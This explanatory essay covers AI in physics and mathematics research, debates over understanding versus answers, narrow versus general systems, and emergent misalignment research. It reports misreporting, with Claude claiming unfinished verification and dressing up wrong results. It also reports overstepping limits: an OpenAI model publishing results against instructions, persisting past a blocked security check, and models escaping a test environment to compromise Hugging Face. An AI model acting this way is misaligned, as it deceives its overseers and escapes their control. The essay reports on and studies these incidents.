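Some recent projects fit this description only loosely. The table shows who did most of the work at each stage in five of them.

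| Project | Question | Main idea | Detailed solution | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula | Physicists | Physicists, then GPT-5.2 Pro | An internal OpenAI model | Physicists |
| Collider calculation | Matthew Schwartz | Claude, corrected by Schwartz | Claude | Schwartz, with some help from GPT-5.2 |
| Theorems about networks of learning programs | Machine-learning theorists | The theorists, plus one lemma from AI | AI agents | The theorists |
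| Nonlinear quantum mechanics | Steve Hsu | GPT-5 | Hsu and GPT-5 | Hsu, AI models and journal reviewers |
| Particles on a lattice | Nathaniel Craig | Craig | GPT-6 Astra | Craig, outside experts, Astra and Lean |

### The gluon formula

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had generally assumed that if one gluon is minus and all the others are plus, the amplitude is zero at the lowest level of precision, where there are no loops. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study thought there was an exception for a special arrangement of the gluons' momenta.

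Guevara worked out the amplitude for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions grew faster than exponentially and the group couldn't simplify them. They tried ChatGPT in spring 2025 without success. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that they tried again the following January, when Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI, invited Strominger to bring a hard problem to the company. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified four of the expressions in a special case, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A more powerful internal model then proved the formula in a 12-hour run. The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

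They also checked the formula with two standard tests, one using a recursion that builds each amplitude from those with fewer gluons and the other using a theorem about what happens to an amplitude as one gluon's energy falls to zero. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) credits people with the key physical insight, which goes back to earlier work by Edward Witten and others, and credits GPT-5.2 with recognising the pattern. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the gluon paper's own account supports this division of credit.

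In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*, a post on his blog 4gravitons, Matt von Hippel compares the models' contribution to a student project. He once helped supervise Guevara in a similar role. He thinks most students could simplify the four expressions with an algebra program, though a beginner might need a couple of weeks, and that guessing the general formula from the simplified ones is easy. He finds the proof more unusual because it starts from an old-fashioned method that none of the physicists was known for using. He would be impressed if a student had picked up the method from colleagues, but is less impressed by a model that learned from the whole literature. He still thinks such suggestions from models could help specialists who rarely read outside their own area.

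He estimates that the 12-hour run did what an unusually bright student might do in several months. He couldn't be sure, because the physicists didn't publish their prompts or say how many attempts the model needed. Prompts can contain a lot of help. Anthropic points out, for example, that one of OpenAI's prompts in the First Proof challenge named the type of argument to try and warned that the setup would need hard thought.

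Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that this was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger said that without the AI, the physicists might have found the trick the next day, or never.

### Errors and who caught them

Schwartz, also a Harvard physicist, described more of what went wrong when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, which measures how evenly the particles from a collision spread out. Near one value of the C-parameter, the usual approximation breaks down, and physicists have to add up an infinite series of large corrections. Schwartz chose a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student because he could check the answer himself.

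Claude worked from a detailed plan and kept its notes in files. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Opus 4.5 used in supervised theoretical physics research workflow*, it reviewed the literature, did the algebra, wrote and ran programs, plotted the results and drafted the paper. The worst error was in the paper's central formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Claude corrected it under Schwartz's direct supervision. Claude also invented terms, oversimplified code and claimed to have verified things it had only partly checked. It sometimes adjusted its output to make a wrong result look right. Such errors are harder to catch than algebra mistakes because the final plot may look just as a physicist expects.

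The project took two weeks and 110 drafts. In *The final few feet*, Duraisamy quotes Schwartz's estimate that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student. Schwartz called this a tenfold acceleration. His estimate for working alone implies a factor of about 6 to 11, so ten is near the top of that range. Nobody did the same calculation without Claude for comparison.

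*How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* gives a rough error rate for proofs and describes how a group of machine-learning theorists used AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of several months. The theorists mostly gave the agents outlines of proofs they already had in mind. The agents also proved a lemma the theorists hadn't known about, which simplified one of the main arguments.

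The theorists found that perhaps a quarter of the proofs these tools produce are wrong. If a paper depends on ten of these proofs and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. An expert who spots an error can usually get the agent to fix it, but someone who misses it may spend days building on a false result. Newer models probably do better, at least in calculations, judging by GPT-6 Astra's score on TheoPhysEval.

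### When the idea comes from a model

In these projects, people brought the question and most of the ideas. In *How useful is AI for research?*, Hsu (2026) describes a project in which the main idea came instead from a model. He tested whether GPT-5 could explain a paper he wrote in 2014 on changes to the basic equations of quantum mechanics, then pressed it to extend the findings to quantum field theory. GPT-5 suggested a formulation of the theory that would show precisely how such changes conflict with relativity, and wrote out the equations. Its suggestion became the core of a peer-reviewed paper.

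Hsu still supplied the earlier paper and recognised that the suggestion was worth pursuing. Models also offered him impressive-looking links to distant subfields that led nowhere. He now has one copy of a model derive a result and prompts another to check it sceptically. He often uses several checkers, sometimes from different model families, since these tend to fail in different ways. This should catch many slips, but models trained on the same papers may share some mistakes.

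Craig, a particle theorist who is spending a year at OpenAI, used Astra to work outside his usual field. Physicists can give the equations of particle physics an exact meaning by replacing continuous space with a grid, or lattice, and studying what happens as the spacing shrinks. This has worked well for the strong force, but physicists have struggled for about 50 years to do the same for the weak force because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Martin Lüscher solved a simpler version of the problem in 1998.

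According to Craig's October 2026 preprint, he proposed a way to extend Lüscher's result and revised it several times with Astra and outside experts. Astra then led work on the final proof. Craig and his colleagues proposed tests, including checks in Lean, and Astra carried them out. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who often criticises claims about AI and physics, wrote about the paper in *AI and Chiral Fermions*. As far as Woit knew, Craig had never published on lattice theories before, and Astra was acting as a mathematician collaborator.

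If more physicists do this, they will be able to work on problems they could not have attempted alone, but they will be less able to notice when the model is wrong. Schwartz could correct Claude's central formula because he knew the subject, whereas a newcomer has to rely more on outside experts and proof checkers.

### A quantum theory of gravity

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. It is the most ambitious of these projects and the hardest to check. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran works at OpenAI, though the preprint lists his affiliation as Stanford. He developed the calculations and proofs with Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI provided the computing.

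In October he had described how he divides the work on another project. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter. The agents develop calculations, explore other approaches and review the arguments.

Physicists usually try to quantise gravity by treating it as small ripples on a fixed background, which leads to infinities that they can't remove. Chandrasekaran starts instead with a causal diamond, the region between light spreading out from one event and light converging on a later one. He solves the classical equations on the edge of the region, which leaves only the quantities that can vary freely, and turns those into quantum operators. He reports a finite result for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical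 particles of gravity, although expanding the same calculation in powers of Newton's constant G gives an infinite one.

A much simpler integral, unrelated to the preprint, shows how both can be true:

∫₁^∞ dk / [k(1 + Gk)] = ln(1 + 1/G)

The right-hand side is finite for any positive G. But if we expand the left-hand side in powers of G before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/k, which is infinite. A finite answer is therefore possible, but it doesn't show that nature follows this theory. Chandrasekaran also reports that his theory gives Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, with a correction that physicists had already calculated in another way.

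A day after the preprint appeared, Oppenheim (2026) replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that it "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". One of his objections applies to any attempt to start from a classical theory and turn its quantities into operators. In classical physics, if x is a particle's position and p its momentum, the factors in x²p² can be multiplied in any order. In quantum theory the order matters, because xp − px = iħ, where ħ is a very small constant. Two reasonable quantum versions of x²p² are xp²x and the average of x²p² and p²x², and they differ by ħ². The classical theory doesn't determine which to use, and different choices can lead to different quantum theories.

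A Russian-language report, *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), describes a further objection. In general relativity, physical laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates. According to the critic it cites, the preprint takes this requirement as an axiom but doesn't prove that a consistent theory can satisfy all its axioms. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the preprint describes one important step as heuristic in a footnote, and that the theory so far makes no measurable predictions. The article also mentions that Jonathan Oppenheim supports a rival theory.

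Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, congratulated Chandrasekaran, while Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt", according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was struck by the amount of work in the paper, which he thought would once have taken years, reports Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Oppenheim had Claude review the paper, and Claude listed more than a dozen problems.

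Most of these reactions came within days, which is hardly enough time to check 83 pages of new physics, so they are weak evidence about whether the theory is right. They do show that one physicist with an agent can now produce a theory faster than other physicists can assess it, because physicists have no equivalent of Lean to check it with.

All of these projects ended in a paper. Few people write up the weeks they spent working on a problem with a model without making progress, so the successes don't show how often this way of working succeeds. They also don't show what the same researchers would have achieved without AI, or whether less experienced ones could repeat the results.

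### Whether answers are the goal

Many mathematicians object to the race for solutions even when the solutions are correct. In June 2026, 16 authors published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration advises mathematicians, organisations and governments, and asks companies to meet the standards that academic researchers follow. According to the University of Edinburgh, it also acknowledges that AI offers major opportunities. The Next Web reports that it tells policymakers "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

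Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, endorsed the declaration. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes him as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. He thinks about his own mathematical ideas without AI.

The protest grew in September, when 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. The medallists argue that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also raise concerns about plagiarism and rushed announcements.

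Terence Tao signed, although he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao now sees companies racing to build powerful, autonomous AI regardless of its value to society. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao said that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone was harming the long-term health of mathematics. The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, so an AI system that solves a problem too soon may leave other approaches unexplored.

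Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example from his own childhood. When he was about 11, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by studying the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

| Sequence | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
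| Third differences | 6, 6 |

He noticed that repeatedly taking the differences between consecutive nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He hadn't proved the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he met it later at school or university.

Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve and that mathematics faces a crisis. He didn't sign the declaration because it seems to treat understanding as the proper aim of every mathematician. Some mathematicians, himself included, want understanding largely because it helps them solve problems, and he doesn't think that attitude is wrong. OpenAI gives him free access to its models but has never paid him. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have removed one of its main reasons for this work.

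Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration more strongly in his reply, which appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs, and thinks this could make them consider more carefully what is worth understanding. He compares famous open problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and now takes only a satellite receiver.

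The comparison works for people who need only the answer, such as a physicist looking for a coefficient. It works less well in pure mathematics, where the people who use a theorem are mostly other mathematicians, who often find the method of proof more useful than the statement. The classification of finite simple groups is also an imperfect precedent, because different people understood different parts of that proof as they wrote it, whereas nobody yet fully understands the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nguyen may still be right that mathematicians will catch up, since they have had the AI proof only since November.

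M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds their declaration disappointing. In his reply, also in Proofs and Prompts, he points out that universities have spent decades rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. As long as that continues, researchers will have a strong reason to use whichever system produces the most results.

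### Whether a narrow tool protects understanding

Narrow tools also produce results that nobody can explain, so choosing them wouldn't solve this problem. Most of Urania's detector designs still have no explanation, and the amplitude transformer predicted coefficients at six loops without providing the formula behind them.

General models can produce unexplained proofs on a much larger scale. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* describes efforts to prove that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong and weak forces, exists as a consistent mathematical theory in four dimensions. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman say they have a proof, but it runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages, and Woit considers it useless in that form. OpenAI also announced a proof and said it had completed a Lean version in October. But its announcement gave few details, and only a small group of experts was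 to have access at first, so other mathematicians can't learn from the proof until they are allowed to read it.

In the knot study, the network only identified a few measurements, and the mathematicians understood the result because they had to do the rest of the work themselves. With a more capable narrow system, they might have much less to do. AlphaProof, for example, works only in Lean, but it can produce a complete proof that no person has read.

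China's Yau Laboratory Alliance plans to develop specialised models on a large scale. According to The Indian Express, it began in October with eight institutions and hopes to connect more than 1,000 scientists, who will work on models for mathematics, on translating proofs into formal languages and on generating conjectures. Even if these models are entirely narrow, they could produce the flood of statements that the medallists fear.

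General models also have the advantage that people can ask them for an explanation. GPT-5.2 Pro helped turn the unwieldy gluon expressions into a formula that physicists could read, and ChatGPT found a short proof about Ramsey graphs. A network that only outputs integers can't do either. But a model's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right, and, as Schwartz found, it may also cover up a mistake.

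A preprint described in The Indian Express argues that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the argument in the paper. If so, Lean never checked the argument that mathematicians are reading. Errors can spread when one unchecked result depends on another. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two used.

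Researchers' understanding of a result depends more on how much of the work they do themselves, and on whether anyone explains the rest, than on how many subjects the system covers. A group that wants to understand its results could use a general agent but publish a proof only once one of its members can explain it.

### How students learn

Narrow tools have a clearer advantage in training students. A student who uses an amplitude transformer must still learn where the coefficients come from, which relations they obey and what to do with them. A general agent can handle all of this for the student, who may then not know which parts were worth learning.

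Students often learn by doing the kind of project that agents now do well. Kagan-Kans reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to reproduce the main part of a Turkish physicist's doctoral work, which had taken the physicist a year and 500 handwritten pages. In his 4gravitons post, von Hippel doubts that professors will replace their students with AI, because they usually assign these projects to educate someone, not to get the result. He worries more that students will give the work to a model and miss the education.

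SAIR, a foundation that Tao co-founded, has suggested that scientists become "architects of verification" who check and direct work instead of doing every calculation. But people learn to check calculations largely by doing them. Schwartz, who wrote a well-known textbook on quantum field theory, could see that Claude's formula was wrong, but a student who had supervised agents from the start of their training might not have noticed.

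*How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* proposes that junior researchers write some papers without AI, much as children learn arithmetic without calculators, and perhaps learn to use AI tools separately. Its authors, who are machine-learning theorists, hope that researchers can eventually think at a higher level, as programmers did once compilers wrote their machine code. The best programmers still learned enough about compilers to understand the compilers' output.

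Karthik Duraisamy says that students who never struggle with a derivation won't be able to finish the hardest part of a problem, but those who do everything by hand may be ten times less productive than they could be. He says nobody knows the right balance.

Students can lose their research topics to AI even if they don't use it. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt. A department can't prevent this by restricting its own students to narrow tools.

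Most of these judgements come from people who trained before agents existed and who may overrate the way they learned. A physics department could test the judgements by letting one group of students use agents for a year and asking another to work without them. Both groups could then look for planted errors in a derivation, including a wrong central formula like the one Schwartz caught.

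## Whether a narrow system stays narrow

A department that restricts its students to narrow tools gains little if those tools soon become broader. How likely that is depends on what makes them narrow. The amplitude transformer was trained on only one kind of data. AlphaEvolve contains a general model, Gemini, but its software uses Gemini only to rewrite code. A chat model that a university sets up as a physics tutor may be limited only by an instruction to stick to physics.

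### What it takes to broaden a system

The amplitude transformer's vocabulary consists of a few letters and numbers, so nobody can ask it about another subject. To broaden it, developers would have to retrain it with a new vocabulary and new data, which would in effect produce a different network. Methods transfer to new problems much more easily than trained networks do. The approach behind AlphaZero now guides searches for Lean proofs and for amplitudes, but people had to build and train a new system in each case.

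Google DeepMind has used both a specialised network and a general model to look for ways to multiply two grids of numbers with as few multiplications as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts AlphaTensor, a specialised transformer trained by reinforcement learning, with AlphaEvolve, which gets its knowledge from a general language model. For two 4 × 4 grids, the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), AlphaTensor improved on Strassen's method at this size only for binary arithmetic, while AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

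AlphaEvolve also needs no retraining for a new subject, only a new starting program and evaluator. Google made it available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes customers who have used it to forecast demand for an online shop, plan routes through a warehouse and model how people age. It is therefore narrow only in the form its tasks take. Google could remove that limit by running Gemini in different software, as it already does in its chat products.

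An instruction is the weakest of these limits. The model keeps all its abilities, and a user may be able to get around it with another sentence. A company can add a filter that rejects questions about other subjects, but anyone who gets access to the model without the filter has a general model.

Fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset, are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues distinguish language models fine-tuned for particle physics from transformers trained from scratch on symbolic calculations. A fine-tuned model may look just as specialised, but it starts with most of what the original model learned. Further training on one subject can affect how it handles others.

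### Mathematics training that improves other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics, using about 47,000 problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model, after the team had removed those with incorrect final answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote its own solutions, and its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

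The team then tested the models on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical questions) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. The table gives average percentage scores. Of the two imitation models, the table includes only the one that did better at mathematics.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
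|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning model's average for other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

Much of the improvement outside mathematics comes from two tests on which the original model did very badly. It scored 10.7 on the planning test, where all the trained models scored above 65. It scored 10.0 on the conversation test, and reinforcement learning raised that to 28.2. When these two tests are excluded, reinforcement learning still added about 10 points on other reasoning and 4 on the remaining tasks. Imitation added only 1 point on other reasoning and lowered the score on the remaining tasks by 30.

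Reinforcement learning seems to have done less damage because it changed the model less. Huan and colleagues asked the models to write an email resigning from a job, then checked how highly the original model would have ranked each word the trained models chose. The ranking had changed at 14 places for the reinforcement-learning model and at 158 for an imitation model, which had started adding words like "Hmm" and "Wait" from the worked solutions. The team also compared more than 20 published models and found the same pattern, though the models differed in many other ways.

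Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model to find counterexamples also improved its scores on ordinary mathematics tests, and that the improvement came from reinforcement learning, not from the imitation stage before it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum score that a model trained on one of four subjects (mathematics, programming, database queries or general reasoning) can be expected to reach in the other three. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in all three other subjects, by as much as 26 points for general reasoning. Training on database queries was the worst preparation for mathematics.

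But imitation doesn't always do harm. In *ROSS* (2026), a model that imitated its own correct mathematics answers also got better at programming and following instructions. The model in Huan's experiment had imitated a different model's writing. A model's own answers are close to what it would normally write, so imitating them probably disturbs its other abilities less.

It is less clear that mathematics itself teaches a model to program. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a model that gained 24.4 points on a programming test after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with almost no programming in its training. But another copy, trained on ordinary chat requests, gained 23.8 points on the same test. That copy also scored 79.2 per cent on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8 for the mathematics-trained copy, and fell slightly behind only on the hardest contest problems. Since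 the gains were so similar, both kinds of training probably helped the model make better use of what it had already learned.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about agents. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks, a model improved on outside tests, including some that required hours of work, although its training included nothing that long. The paper attributes this to "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of programming.

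A laboratory that trains a general model to be better at mathematics should therefore expect it to become better at programming and perhaps a more persistent agent. The laboratory would have to test for those abilities separately, because a mathematics test won't measure them.

### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

Training on one task can also change how a model treats people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then began to give hostile, deceptive or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

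*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the effect was, because nobody had picked those 48 questions for their results.

When the researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the code itself affected the model less than what it implied about its author's intentions.

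Betley and colleagues also trained a model to continue lists of numbers with ones that have sinister associations, such as 666. This model gave misaligned answers too, but only when the questions had a similar format to the training examples. Even a dataset of only numbers can therefore affect a language model's behaviour, because the model has learned from ordinary text what people associate with particular numbers.

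Other researchers have since found the effect in several models and subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance, but not after good advice in the same area. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from a Llama model from zero to 40.7 per cent.

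The effect is also uneven, so a few test questions may miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly kept the model better aligned while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

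*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers an explanation. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad data from each of four unrelated subjects strengthened the same pattern of internal activity, which was already present before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked this pattern during training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been trained on bad data, up to 45.4 per cent of answers were misaligned. The pattern is therefore probably a cause of the misalignment and not just a symptom.

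Mathematicians who fine-tune a model on correct proofs have little reason to expect this problem, judging by the results for good advice. Errors in the training data are more of a concern, because subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. But the security-course experiment suggests that an honest mistake in a lemma would matter less than an answer that seemed intended to hurt someone. The effect may also be easy to reverse, since training on about 200 harmless examples suppressed it in the insecure-code case.

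### Results that speed up AI development

A system can stay within its own field and still help developers build general AI. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a small program, called a kernel, that constantly multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

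These two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5 per cent of the training time. If its share is f, making it 1.23 times as fast saves

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19f

of the total, and 0.19f = 0.01 gives f ≈ 0.05. However much AlphaEvolve improved this kernel, it could never have saved more than that 5 per cent. To speed up training a great deal, it would have to improve many parts of the process.

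DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources, and sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, another kernel that transformers use, by as much as 32.5 per cent. It also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. Kernel work that had taken experts weeks now took days of automated experiments.

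These gains feed back into AlphaEvolve because it runs on Gemini and gets better results with a stronger model. But judging by these figures, the feedback is weak. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve its training time (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). The saving in engineers' time may matter more because it lets a company try more ideas.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It had also found better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage) in two days instead of months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Some customers reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers after three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidate programs, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius. Schrödinger, which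 simulates molecules for drug discovery, made both training and running its molecular models about four times as fast. The customers' software may have had more room for improvement than Google's.

All these figures come from Google or its customers, who have reason to report their best results. Still, the speed of a kernel is quite easy to measure, and Google has put several of these changes into everyday use.

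### Narrow programs in the hands of an agent

Particle physicists have long used separate programs for the stages of testing a new theory. FeynRules turns a theory into rules for calculation. MadGraph uses those rules to simulate collisions, Pythia works out how the resulting particles decay, and Delphes simulates the detector. MadAnalysis then counts the simulated events that an experiment would select. These programs calculate a theory's consequences, but a physicist has to choose the theory.

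Agrawal, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *The FERMIACC*, connected the programs to agents that run on OpenAI's general models. FERMIACC reads an experimental paper that reports something unexpected, such as a bump in a graph, and one agent proposes new particles that could explain it. A second agent grades the proposal as pass, refine or fail on six points, including novelty and physical consistency, and the worst grade determines what happens next. If the proposal needs work, another agent repairs it. Once it passes, the software runs it through the physics programs and stores the outcome in a database for use in later proposals.

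The system gets varied ideas by running the proposing agent at different "temperatures". A language model gives each possible next word a score s and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, the first is 7.4 times as likely as the second when T = 1, but only 2.7 times as likely when T = 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more unusual proposals.

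The team first tried FERMIACC on a bump at 750 GeV, which led to more than 500 papers before it turned out to be a statistical fluctuation. FERMIACC's proposals covered most of the kinds of theory physicists had suggested at the time, but the underlying model's training data probably included them. A more recent anomaly, in collisions that produce four jets of particles, was a better test because it had only three published explanations besides the experimenters' own. FERMIACC proposed different ones, but their new particles interacted too weakly with gluons for collisions to produce enough of them to explain the data. One of its proposals for the 750 GeV bump had the same flaw.

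The simulations exposed this mistake, and a physicist would normally respond by adjusting the theory and trying again. FERMIACC is designed to do this too, although the published examples come from single runs. MadGraph itself is unchanged, but the complete system now chooses what to simulate and can decide what to try next. Branwen expects users to want this change. A safety test of MadGraph alone would reveal little about the complete system.

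A system that combines a language model, a harness and physics programs can be riskier by Aguirre's standards than any of its parts. The language model adds breadth, the harness lets the system act autonomously, and the physics programs do calculations that the language model might get wrong.

But the physics programs also restrict the agents. FeynRules rejects theories that break basic physical principles, and the software around it blocks whole classes of theory that the later programs can't handle, including any with new force-carrying particles of the usual kind. The agents that propose theories must answer in a fixed format, and the system keeps records of its runs for people to inspect. While these restrictions are in place, FERMIACC is narrower than the general model it uses.

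The team can change these limits, which are in the software, and hopes to extend FERMIACC to other kinds of physics data. The system's abilities may also grow without any change to the software. Agrawal and colleagues cite Sutton's bitter lesson as a reason for using general models, since they expect FERMIACC to improve whenever those models do. A safety assessment would therefore become outdated when OpenAI released a new model, even if the rest of the system stayed the same.

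AlphaEvolve can also become a component of a general agent's work. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius mention an add-on that lets coding agents such as Claude Code use AlphaEvolve. The agent can then set up a search in which another general model writes the programs.

### Networks that have learned only one problem

A network trained from scratch on a single problem can't gain other abilities from more training on it. The amplitude transformer won't get better at programming because it has no programming ability to improve. Bad data can't turn it hostile either. It may output 666 as a coefficient, but its training data included no text that gives the number a sinister meaning. Researchers have found both effects in language models, which have already learned a great deal about other subjects and about people. A mathematics-only language model such as Limite is a less certain case, because it learned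 from textbooks and solutions written in ordinary language.

Whether a narrow system can speed up AI development depends on the problem it solves. The coefficients of an amplitude don't help anyone build a language model. AlphaTensor was just as specialised, but it searched for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, and AI training consists largely of such multiplications. A law that exempted narrow systems would therefore also exempt some of the work of building general ones.

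An agent can use any of these networks as a tool. The amplitude transformer would still return only whole numbers, but the agent could use them however its harness allowed. A network's owners can prevent this by controlling who runs it, but once they publish the weights, anyone can connect it to an agent.

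## Whether narrow tools do less harm

An AI system can do harm by taking actions that nobody asked for, or by producing a result that its user wanted and then misuses. A narrow design protects well against unwanted actions but does much less to prevent misuse.

### What agents did unasked in 2026

The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model acted against instructions during limited internal use. In one case, it found a better way to train a small language model and had instructions to share its results only within the company, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In another case, the model tried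 to get other systems' private solutions and kept trying after a security check blocked its first attempt.

Neither account describes the model as doing mathematics at the time. But OpenAI attributes the incidents to the same persistence that makes the model useful for open problems. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, which is a concern if an agent is to work on a theorem for weeks.

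OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When the company replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious problems over the next several weeks. The trial was short, and OpenAI was judging its own safeguards.

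In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got out of their test environment and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its general-purpose models.

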